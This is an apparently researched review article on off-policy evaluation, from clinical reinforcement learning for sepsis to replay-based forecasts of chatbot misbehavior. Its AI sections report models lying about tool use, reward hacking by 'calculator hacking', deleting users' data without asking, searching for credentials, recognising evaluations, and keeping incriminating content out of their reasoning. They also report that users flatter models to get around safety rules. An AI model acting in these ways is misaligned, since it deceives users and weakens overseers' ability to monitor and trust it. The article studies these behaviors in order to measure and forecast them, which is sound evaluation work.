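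Frost's group found that this remedy creates a different error. Suppose a nurse measures a patient's blood glucose at 2:10, finds it high and raises the insulin dose at 2:24. With 1-hour intervals, the dose change is paired with the readings from 1:00 to 2:00, when glucose may have been normal. The high reading that prompted the change is recorded in the next state, where it looks like a result of the insulin. In records from 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin, the order of cause and effect was reversed in more than 70% of such pairs, and longer intervals made the problem worse. This is plausible because staff typically raised the dose 14 minutes after a high reading, and two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same 1-hour interval 77% of the time and in the same 4-hour interval 94% of the time.

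To see whether this matters for patients, the researchers used a diabetes simulator that American regulators accept in place of animal studies. They trained programs on the same simulated records, either with the original timing or grouped into fixed intervals, then let each program treat virtual patients it hadn't seen. Two standard learning algorithms beat the simulated clinician when trained on the original timing. With 4-hour intervals, every program did worse than the clinician. Fitted Q evaluation on the grouped data predicted that programs would do 1.5 to 3 times as well as the clinician, but they matched or fell short of it.

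This is some of the clearest evidence that a retrospective score can be wrong, because the policy's true performance can be measured in the simulator. The experiment may exaggerate the problem for sepsis, though. The time between simulated decisions was random, whereas doctors tend to act when a patient gets worse. The experiment also didn't cover methods like the AI Clinician's, which plan with a model of the patient. OVISS averaged measurements within each hour, so it may have a milder form of the same fault.

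### Different scores, different winners

Researchers can also change which policy looks best by changing how they score the policies. *Position* (2024), a paper arguing for a critical reassessment of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The algorithms' scores varied a lot with the evaluation measure and with the definitions of states, actions and rewards. Under some combinations, random policies scored higher than the learned ones. A favorable score from a single set-up is therefore weak evidence for a policy. The OVISS results with equal reward weights are a milder example of this sensitivity to the set-up.

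The choice of estimator alone can affect the result of an evaluation. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) evaluates simple sepsis policies on MIMIC-III using organ failure scores, where lower is better. It compares an existing estimator with a new one designed for records in which some actions are hidden.

| Policy | Existing estimator | New estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Always give intravenous treatment | 66.29 (63.78 to 68.79) | 62.10 (60.16 to 64.04) |
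| Never give it | 67.15 (62.42 to 71.88) | 68.63 (67.03 to 70.22) |

We can't tell the two policies apart with the existing estimator, but with the new one, treating everyone is clearly better. The new estimate is outside the existing estimator's 95% interval. Both intervals account for chance differences between patients, but neither accounts for possible errors in the estimator's assumptions.

### What randomized trials show about the drugs

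Several randomized trials have tested the treatments that these programs recommend, but none has tested the programs' rules. Some of the trials are more relevant to the learned advice than others.

VASST (2008) is the closest trial to OVISS. Its researchers randomly assigned 778 patients already on norepinephrine to vasopressin or more norepinephrine. After 28 days, 35.4% of the vasopressin group and 39.3% of the norepinephrine group had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.85, so VASST is compatible with both the benefit estimated in OVISS and no benefit. Kalimouttou and colleagues point to a VASST subgroup with less severe shock, in which vasopressin seemed to work better, but the evidence that the effect differed by severity was weak (P = 0.10).

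VANISH (2016) compared vasopressin with norepinephrine as the first drug in 409 patients, so it didn't address when to add a second one. It found no survival benefit, but fewer patients in the vasopressin group needed dialysis or similar kidney support. This gives some support to another OVISS finding, that the odds of needing such support were 0.47 times as high when care matched the rule. The published interval for that figure, 0.46 to 0.49, is suspiciously narrow. In the external data, fewer than half as many patients received kidney support as died, so this estimate should be less precise than the mortality estimate. The analysis may have treated many hours from the same patient as independent observations. *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk*, an observational study of patients with cirrhosis, found no such kidney benefit from adding vasopressin in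 the first six hours.

A drug with no benefit on average might still help if a program picks the right patients and the right moment. The Bottom Line mentions this common criticism of intensive care trials, and it is a fair defense of learned policies. The defense is weaker for OVISS than for a more selective rule, because OVISS gives vasopressin to 87% of patients. Most of its benefit would have to come from better timing or from an average effect that the trials were too small to detect.

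The observational evidence on when to start vasopressin is also ambiguous. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, reports that patients who started it at higher norepinephrine doses or lactate levels died more often, and attributes this to how sick they were rather than to the timing. Patients whose doctors wait until the norepinephrine dose is high are sicker by then, so the same records could make early treatment look good even if timing didn't matter. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, summarize the randomized trials as showing no clearly best option after norepinephrine.

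CLOVERS (2023) is the most relevant trial for the AI Clinician, because the program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. The trial assigned 1,563 patients with sepsis and low blood pressure to 24 hours of either restricted fluids with earlier vasopressors or more generous fluids. By day 90, 14.0% of the restrictive group and 14.9% of the other group had died before going home. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.4 percentage points lower mortality with restriction to 2.6 points higher. A general shift toward less fluid and earlier vasopressors therefore doesn't halve mortality in patients like these. The trial can't rule out a larger benefit from doses tailored to each patient over three days, but nearly all of the advantage in the AI Clinician's score would have to come from that tailoring.

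### Has anyone tested a learned policy on patients?

Only a few newer studies have answered the criticisms. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 relied entirely on historical records, two used simulators and three tested their policies on people. The three human trials, none of which involved sepsis, concerned insulin for type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery.

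The diabetes study, which Wang and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, had 16 hospital patients and no control group. The patients' average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. This is encouraging evidence that doctors can use the system safely, but glucose often improves in hospital anyway, so the trial can't show that the learned policy was better than ordinary care. The incontinence study was a pilot to test feasibility.

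Researchers have run randomized trials of programs that learn while in use. In REINFORCE (2024), a program adjusted the text messages it sent to encourage people with diabetes to take their medication. The designers of such a program don't need to estimate its value from someone else's decisions.

Kalimouttou's team say their rule needs a randomized trial before doctors use it. If the rule really lowers mortality from 41% to 36%, then by a standard calculation the trial would need about 1,500 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, which would make it roughly twice the size of CLOVERS.

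## What changes when past conversations can be rerun through a new model?

Unlike a hospital with its patients, a developer can go back to a stored conversation, delete the old model's last response and have a new model write another. This procedure, called replay, makes most of the clinical methods unnecessary. The developer doesn't have to estimate how the old model chose its responses. Lack of support is not an obstacle, because the new model can give responses that never occur in the logs. And if the new model receives the same full input as the old one, its response can't depend on unrecorded information about the conversation.

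Medical researchers can already run a learned policy on recorded patient states and see which doses it recommends, but they can't find out whether those patients would have lived if they had received those doses. Rerunning past conversations through a new model likewise shows how it would respond, but not what would happen next. That is enough for some purposes, such as measuring how often a model lies about having used a tool, because a grader can judge this by reading the response. It is much harder to judge whether a response would have helped the user, because the user never saw it.

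### Why not reweight the old responses?

A developer could copy the clinical approach by keeping the old responses and giving each one an importance weight. The weights would be exact, because both models assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word), but they would be useless for responses of ordinary length.

Suppose the new model typically gives each token of the old model's responses a probability 2% lower than the old model did. Over 500 tokens, these differences compound, so a typical old response is more than 20,000 times less likely under the new model.

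Call this total D. The logarithm of the weight then averages −D. If the log weights are roughly normal with variance σ², the average weight is e^(−D + σ²/2). With full support the average weight must be 1, so σ² = 2D. The average squared weight is e^(−2D + 2σ²), which equals e^(2D). The effective sample size, as a share of the data, is therefore

(average weight)² / (average squared weight) = e^(−2D)

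At D = 10 the share is e⁻²⁰, or about two billionths. A log of 1.3 million conversations would carry as much information as 0.003 fresh conversations, and matching 100 fresh ones would take about 49 billion old ones. Real log weights are only roughly normal, so the exponent could be off, but even a share of e⁻¹⁰ would make the log equivalent to only 59 fresh conversations. A developer might not notice the problem, because the effective sample size computed from an actual set of weights can never fall below 1.

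Reweighting can still work for very short outputs or nearly identical models. With the same 2% difference, a 50-token response has D = 1, and the effective share is about 14%.

Replaying past conversations requires no importance weights, because the new model writes every response. If a behavior occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses, 200,000 replays will contain about 20 cases, and the estimated rate will have a relative standard error of about 22%.

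### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI has published the most detailed test of replay as a way to predict a model's behavior. Williams and colleagues call their version deployment simulation. They sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the deployed model and discard everything after each sampled message. The candidate model then writes the next response to the remaining conversation, called the prefix, in a setting that resembles the live product.

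An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking. The team adds any new kind to its list, writes grading instructions for every kind and then freezes them. GPT-5 Thinking grades the responses, and the share it flags for each kind is the forecast. After release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and checks whether they missed any important kind of misbehavior, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast was to the actual rate.

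In their notation, X is the candidate model, Y is the deployed one, and r(X→Y) is the rate of some misbehavior when X responds to prefixes from Y's conversations. They want to know r(X), the rate of that misbehavior in X's own conversations after release.

Replay stops after a single response. Going further requires simulating the user's next message too. The team tried several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

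The study covers the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The team made its forecasts for the first two releases after they had happened. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior on 6 March 2026, before release. It then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. OpenAI's public announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered, without making this distinction. Not having seen the results still protects against fitting the forecasts to them, but the published forecasts weren't available to anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4.

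### Which way will each rate move?

A developer deciding whether to release a model mainly wants to know what will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with Challenging Prompts, an older OpenAI test made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The older test covers nine kinds of disallowed content, so three releases give 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction of those changes correctly 12 times, and the older test did so 7 times.

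The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* reports that 92% of error trends were predicted correctly, but doesn't mention that this figure covers only large changes. Across all 27 comparisons, simulation was right in 20 and the older test in 16.

The sample is small, with 13 cases, and only four come from GPT-5.4, the one release with blinded forecasts. Simulation got all four right and the older test got two. Across all 13, the two methods disagreed five times, and simulation was right each time. Three of those five cases concern extremist content. The older test had found no violations there by any of the models, so it couldn't predict a change, and the team counted each tie as a miss. Being unable to predict a change is a weakness of the older test, but much of simulation's lead comes from this one category.

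### A tie with the previous model's rate

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because the rates vary so widely. In GPT-5.4's conversations they range from 2 to 322 per 100,000 responses, so any forecast that gets the common and rare categories roughly in order will correlate strongly with them. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that just repeats GPT-5.2's measured rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

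The team's main registered hypothesis was that simulation would beat this simple rule, but it didn't. Simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
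| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The scoring rule weights common behaviors heavily. Simulation gained a lot by predicting the jump in lying about tools, but lost almost exactly as much on fabricated facts. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

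The result also changed when the team found that they had mistakenly copied GPT-5.2's registered rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268. The error made the simple rule look worse than it was, and with it p was 0.20. They published both versions, along with another correction that strengthened the Challenging Prompts baseline and so weakened their own case.

Williams and colleagues attribute the tie partly to how little changed between the two models. In many categories GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2, so the old rate was a good prediction. They point out that simulation came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But selecting those categories favors simulation, because they are the ones where the old rate turned out to be badly wrong, and nobody knows before release which those are.

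A developer has to start from the forecast instead. The GPT-5.4 forecast differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. In five of these, the real rate then moved in the forecast direction. The exceptions were harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

The harassment error came from comparing a simulated rate with a measured one, which made the rate appear to fall. The simulation put GPT-5.2's harassment rate at 38, well below the 56 measured in real conversations. Its forecast for GPT-5.4 was 37, about the same as its figure for GPT-5.2, and the real rate did stay about the same. Comparing two simulated rates cancels any bias that affects both models equally, and OpenAI later adopted this approach.

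### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model earns credit in training without doing what its developers intended.

Replay produced both its best and its worst result on this behavior. When the team retrospectively simulated the release of GPT-5.1, the automated audit would have found the trick before any user saw it. The trick was the only significant new kind of misalignment the team knows of in ChatGPT conversations over the period. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer reading the forecast would have concluded that the problem had almost gone away since GPT-5.2, when it had actually tripled.

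The two results are compatible because an audit can discover a behavior from a few clear examples, whereas a forecast must get the behavior's frequency right. The successful audit is only one case, and the team notes that the behavior was relatively common, so it provides little evidence about rarer failures.

### Old conversations or an unrealistic setting?

A forecast can go wrong because the new model's conversations differ from the old model's, or because replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations. The ratio of the real rate to the forecast then splits into two factors:

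r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.2) = [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4→5.2)] × [r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.4)]

The first bracket measures prefix shift, because only the source of the prefixes changes while the model and the replay setting stay the same. The second compares GPT-5.4's rate in replay with its rate in real use, both in its own conversations, so any difference beyond chance must come from the setting. If prefix shift halves the forecast and the setting doubles it, the two factors cancel and the forecast will be right by luck.

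The setting caused most of the large errors. With a perfect setting, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the setting must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was that they generated responses through a different software pipeline from the one that serves real users, a mismatch they have since corrected. Tools are a harder problem because their original state may be gone.

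Replaying a model on its own conversations is a much better check than the AI Clinician team's simulated death rate, which was almost certain to match the records. Nobody fits the replay setting to the measured rate of misbehavior, so this check can fail, as it did for calculator hacking.

Prefix shift has a close counterpart in medicine. If a new policy gives less fluid on the first day, then by the second day its patients will be in states that the old doctors seldom produced. Importance weights adjust for this but leave few patients with any weight. Replay makes no such adjustment, and the new model writes only a single response to a conversation that the old model conducted.

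This matters most for behavior that builds up gradually. A model that flatters users a little in every response may lead them, over 20 turns, into conversations that the old model would never have produced. Replay would show only single steps from the old conversations. Responses that encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance on the model were three times as common in real use as forecast (32 against 11 per 100,000). Prefix shift may have contributed, but it never exceeded a factor of about 2.5, so it can't explain the whole error.

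The small effect of prefix shift in this study may not carry over to other releases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are versions of the same product, and the team measured GPT-5.4's real behavior between 7 and 21 days after release, before users had much time to change their habits. Williams and colleagues warn that the method may not cope with a sudden change in what a model can do. They also found that misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to OpenAI's standing instructions for the models may explain some of that. They now think the most recent conversations would have made better prefixes than the ones they sampled from a long period.

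Neither factor includes errors by the grader. If the grader misses half of all lies about tools, it will do so both before and after release, so the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high. The study therefore shows how well OpenAI can predict its own grader's labels. Such predictions are still useful for spotting changes, as long as the grader makes the same mistakes with both models.

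### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has since included replay results in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast rates by replaying recent GPT-5.4 conversations. OpenAI called the method experimental and acknowledged "sometimes significant biases", which were visible when GPT-5.4 responded to prefixes from its own conversations.

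By July the method had improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) bases its forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, on two simulations, in which Sol and GPT-5.5 each responded to prefixes from GPT-5.5's conversations. OpenAI forecast about 40% more disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, about 40% fewer harmful responses on mental health, and about 30% fewer false claims of completed work. These were among the few changes that passed its test for statistical significance. The test was lenient, though. It used a 10% threshold with no correction for the number of categories, so one in ten unchanged categories would pass by chance.

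OpenAI also measured how realistic the replay was. When GPT-5.5 responded to its own prefixes, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. A low median error doesn't rule out another miss like the one on calculator hacking. OpenAI reports seeing no calculator hacking in the simulation of Sol, but this is reassuring only if the same setting reproduces the calculator hacking that occurs in real conversations.

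OpenAI never scored the GPT-5.5 forecasts. It explains that it had changed the simulation pipeline so much that the new measurements were no longer comparable with the April estimates. This undercuts one of the method's main attractions, that anyone with access to the traffic can check a forecast within weeks of release. Keeping a working copy of the April measurement procedure might have avoided the problem, and the published method includes freezing that procedure. OpenAI says it will prioritize scoring forecasts for later cards.

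OpenAI came closer to a scored forecast when it replayed employees' sessions with its coding agents, using another model to imitate the responses of outside tools. It counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5 in replay, and monitoring of Sol's real use inside the company showed increases of similar size. Some of the prefixes came from employees' sessions with an early version of Sol. Using such prefixes is a sensible way to reduce prefix shift, but only developers who first try out a model internally can do it.

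OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeated the exercise on 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. The difference is too large to be chance if the tasks are independent, and a different mix of tasks can't explain it because both models started from the same prefixes. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. The card's main sections contain no forecast for ChatGPT conversations, and the forecasting section doesn't score the July predictions.

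### Can the model tell that it is in a replay?

Studying patients' records doesn't change them, but a language model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Standard evaluations are easy to recognize because many contain exam-style questions or artificial coding tasks. A replayed conversation should be harder to recognize as a test because it starts with a real user's words.

Williams and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it to classify each one as real use or an evaluation.

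| Source of the conversation | Classified as an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% |
| Replay | 5.1% |
| Six groups of standard evaluations | 98.9% to 100% |

Many of the false alarms in real use came from people informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The team also searched the models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment. It found such remarks in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replays, but in 27% of a set of evaluations designed to provoke scheming.

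A reply to the online post about the study by Williams and colleagues suggests why a replay might, surprisingly, arouse less suspicion than real use. Models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or something unexpected happens, such as a file changing since they last read it, and these events occur in real use too.

The experiment is an easy case for replay because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which it had written the earlier responses. A new model has to continue from another model's responses, and in coding sessions it also has to work with simulated tools. Under those conditions, the replays matched the original sessions much less closely. In the September replay of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models.

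Astra may think about tests more often than earlier models even in real use, so these figures don't show that the replay made it more suspicious. To find out, OpenAI would need the rate from Astra's own real sessions. OpenAI gives more weight to a different check, in which another model was given a real session and a replay and tried to pick the real one. It chose the replay 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But this check measures how realistic a session looks to that model, and Astra may notice different clues.

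OpenAI also removed every task in which either model had mentioned being evaluated. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so openly stated suspicion doesn't explain its better result, though unstated suspicion might. In the same card, OpenAI reports that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. If a model doesn't mention being evaluated, that is therefore weaker evidence that it suspected nothing than it was for earlier models.

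## Can usage logs show which AI model serves people better?

Replay shows what a new model would write, but not how users would react to it. Logs contain real reactions, such as ratings and follow-up messages, but only to the responses users received. If a developer uses those reactions to compare two deployed models, confounding is a problem again, because people and software don't choose between models at random.

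### When the better model gets the harder tasks

Many AI services use a router, a program that sends each request to one of several models to balance quality against cost. Suppose a router handles 7,000 easy requests and 3,000 hard ones, and sends most of the hard ones to a large model.

| Requests | Small model | Satisfied users | Large model | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6,300 | 5,670 (90%) | 700 | 658 (94%) |
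| Hard | 300 | 120 (40%) | 2,700 | 1,620 (60%) |
| All | 6,600 | 5,790 (88%) | 3,400 | 2,278 (67%) |

The large model has a higher satisfaction rate than the small model on both kinds of request, but its overall rate is 21 points lower, so a developer who relied on the overall rates would retire the better model. If each model had handled every request, the large one would have satisfied 84% of users and the small one 75%.

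*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, a survey by Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), uses the same situation as a leading example. It distinguishes identifiability, which is whether an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would reveal the answer, from estimation, which is how precisely we can calculate the answer from the data we have. In the router example, the answer is identifiable if the log records difficulty, because importance weights can then give both models the same mix of easy and hard requests. If difficulty isn't recorded, collecting a larger log doesn't make the answer identifiable.

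In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) train new routers on logs using a doubly robust estimator. They assume that the recorded query captures everything that influenced both the choice of model and the outcome. This assumption is more plausible for a router than for a doctor, because a router is software and its developer can store all its inputs. The method also needs support, meaning that each model must have had some chance of receiving each kind of query. This condition fails if, for example, the router always sends legal questions to the large model.

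Users who pick a model from a menu are harder to adjust for. Someone may switch to the large model because the small one has just failed in another window, or because the work matters and they plan to check the answer closely. Users might not mention either reason in the prompt. Frauen and colleagues say it is an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to adjust for such differences.

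### Separating the response from the reaction

Jin and Syrgkanis deal with hidden confounding by separating what each model would write from how users would react to it. Their causal graph has five variables. X is the recorded context, such as the prompt, and U is everything unrecorded about the user. A is the model, M is its response, and Y is the outcome, such as a rating between 0 and 1. U influences both A and Y, which causes the confounding. A influences Y only through M, and U has no direct influence on M because the model has access only to its input.

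Suppose everyone asks the same question, and one model always gives a short answer while another always gives a long one. Half the users prefer the short answer and would rate it 0.9 and the long one 0.5. The other half would rate the short answer 0.3 and the long one 0.8. If 80% of each group choose the model that suits them, the logged ratings average 0.78 for the short answer and 0.74 for the long one. But the short answer would average 0.60 if everyone received it, and the long one would average 0.65.

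The logged averages correctly describe how satisfied people are with the model they chose, but they mislead a developer who wants to replace both models with one. No adjustment based on the log alone can fix this, because the same log could also arise if everyone had the same tastes and the short answer really were better.

Jin and Syrgkanis therefore combine three sources. The log is large, but users chose their own models. A small experiment assigns models at random and records the outcomes. Replay supplies each model's responses. In the experiment, people who like brevity are as likely as anyone else to get the long answer, so the average rating of a response there is a fair score for it:

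r*(x, m) = E[Y | X = x, M = m, in the experiment]

The value of model a in context x is the average of these scores over the responses that a produces in replay, and its overall value μ(a) averages that over all contexts:

q(x, a) = E[r*(x, M)], where M comes from replaying model a on x

μ(a) = E[q(X, a)]

The log doesn't appear in any of these formulas and can help only with estimating r*. Estimating r* is difficult because responses rarely recur word for word, so any scoring rule has to generalize from similar ones. A program can learn a rough rule from thousands of logged ratings, then use the randomized ratings to correct the rule's bias. If the bias follows a simple pattern, such as favoring short answers, a few randomized ratings may be enough.

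The experiment could also identify each model's value without replay, by averaging the ratings that model received. But replay lets all the models share one scoring rule. With 20 models and 200 randomized ratings, the shared rule is fitted to all 200, while each model's simple average uses only about 10.

The result depends on five assumptions, which could fail in fairly ordinary ways.

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
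|---|---|
| The experiment assigns models at random | Participants switch back to their favorite model |
| Replay produces the same range of responses as live use, and the experiment covers that range | The live model had access to a tool that replay lacks |
| A given user reacts to a given response in the same way inside and outside the experiment | People rate more carefully when they know they are in a study |
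| The user affects the response only through the recorded input, in a single exchange | Over several turns, the user steers the conversation |
| The experiment's prompts are typical of those the developer cares about | The experiment covers only office hours |

The graph's assumption that the model affects the outcome only through its response is also easy to violate. It fails if users can see the model's name and rate it by reputation, or if one model takes longer to respond.

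### Twenty randomized labels or two hundred

Jin and Syrgkanis tested several ways of combining the sources, but they simulated both the log and the experiment. In their main benchmark, 20 models summarized 48 difficult news articles, and a language model scored the summaries for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. The researchers invented four types of user who weight these qualities differently. Each method then recommended a model for new articles. The table shows how far the recommended model's score fell below the best model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

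| Method | 2,000 logged, 20 randomized | 2,000 logged, 200 randomized | 20,000 logged, 20 randomized | 20,000 logged, 200 randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Both, pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |

Using the log reduced the loss with 20 randomized labels but slightly increased it with 200. These differences are tiny, and some may be noise. With 20 labels, the log reduced the loss by 0.0042 in one case and 0.0020 in the other. The experiment-only method ignores the log, so its results in those two cases should match, but they differ by 0.003.

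The log did well without any randomized labels because the confounding in this benchmark did little damage to the recommendations. The researchers set the strength of that confounding themselves, whereas in a real log it is unknown.

The best method also depended on the question. One method used the log only to learn which features of a summary matter, then scored those features with the randomized labels. It estimated each model's average score most accurately, with a typical error of 0.020, compared with 0.048 for the log alone and 0.084 for the experiment alone. But it ranked last of six at recommending a model for each article. In a second benchmark, on fixing software bugs, a similar method did well when the reward depended mostly on how small and focused the fix was, and poorly when the reward depended on whether the fix worked. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any deployment decision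 with a live randomized evaluation.

### Reusing human ratings of an older model

A developer may have human ratings of an old model's responses but none of the new model's. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, propose a way to reuse the old ratings. Both models answer prompts of the same kind, and a language model acts as a judge and scores all the responses. The human ratings then serve to correct the judge:

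V̂ = (1/N) Σ ĝ(z̃ⱼ) + Σ wᵢ [g*(zᵢ) − ĝ(zᵢ)]

Here z̃ⱼ is one of the new model's N responses with its prompt, and zᵢ is an old response with its prompt. The judge's score is ĝ, the human rating is g*, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The first term is the judge's average score for the new model, and the second estimates how far off the judge is.

With equal weights, this is an existing method called prediction-powered inference. It gives the wrong score when the judge makes different errors on the two models. Suppose the judge overrates long answers by 0.2 and scores the rest correctly. If 10% of the old model's answers and 60% of the new model's answers are long, equal weights lower the new model's score by 0.02, when it should fall by 0.12.

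OTROPE gives more weight to old responses that resemble the new ones. It converts each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the weights that best match the old responses to the new using optimal transport, a technique for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. This avoids ordinary importance weights, which are useless for long responses.

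The reweighting works only if the old responses cover every region of the embedding space where the new ones fall, and if the judge's errors change gradually between similar texts. The second condition is doubtful for factual mistakes. Two medical answers that differ only in one wrong dose have almost the same embedding, but the judge may score one correctly and miss the error in the other. If the judge is already accurate, neither condition matters much because there is little to correct.

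OTROPE also assumes that a human rating depends only on the prompt and the response. If the ratings came from users who had chosen the old model, their preferences would carry over into the estimate for the new one, because OTROPE can't correct for who did the rating, only for changes in what the models write.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a public collection of human preferences between pairs of responses. They estimated how often people would prefer a given model's responses to its opponents'. Weighting the small judges rather than counting them equally reduced the average error from 8.6 to 4.9 percentage points for GPT-4 and from 7.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 10.3 points and varied a lot between repetitions. The improvements are clear, but an error of 5 or 10 points is still too large for choosing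 between two models of similar quality. The method also covers only single responses.

### Who clicks the thumbs-up?

All these methods need an outcome to measure, and user ratings are the easiest to collect. But users choose whether to leave a rating. Suppose model A satisfies 90% of its users and model B satisfies 80%, and 6% of dissatisfied users rate either model. If 2% of A's satisfied users and 5% of B's leave a rating, perhaps because B is friendlier, then 75% of A's ratings are positive and 77% of B's, so the worse model scores higher. Assigning the models at random wouldn't help, because users decide whether to rate after they have seen the response.

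A positive reaction may also have little to do with quality. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined feedback in two public collections of chats. The researchers read some of the associated prompts and found many attempts to get around a model's safety rules, in which users praised the model to encourage harmful behavior.

Even sincere approval can be a poor guide to a user's interests. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions. The most common severe risk, distortion of the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm had above-average thumbs-up rates.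 Yet some users who had sent personal messages drafted by the model later regretted it and said the words weren't their own.

These ratings don't prove that users prefer to be misled or to have decisions made for them. People who have such conversations may rate everything generously, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma's group partly avoided this problem by comparing several responses to the same invented prompt, using a preference model, a program trained to predict which responses people prefer. The model sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more potential for harm, although its training was meant to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers.

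OpenAI has used users' reactions for a more modest purpose, to find cases where its models did something wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how language models search old ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, then check whether ChatGPT was at fault. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to have broken OpenAI's published rules in conversations with these signs. In one of them, it wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows, and the user came back to say that all their data was gone, a complaint that replay could not have produced.

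Sheahan uses sentiment to find conversations worth reviewing and says it is not a goal or a training target. Sentiment would be a poor measure of a model's effect, because people get upset for reasons unrelated to the model. In one case, the search picked up a possible scam only because the user had described their own distress in messages asking someone else for a gift card. Many violations will also have no visible effect on the user's mood. If 5% of conversations show a decline in sentiment and these are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they account for less than 10% of all conversations with violations.

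### Does heavy chatbot use make people lonely?

People who use chatbots heavily tend to be lonelier than those who don't, and *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being. Chatbots may be making people lonely, but people who are already lonely may also use them more. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied this with both usage data and a randomized trial.

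Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to look for emotional content, such as seeking support or expressing affection, in a sample of about 400,000 ordinary conversations. Most kinds of emotional content were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. A developer with only these data might conclude that talking aloud makes people more emotionally involved with a chatbot.

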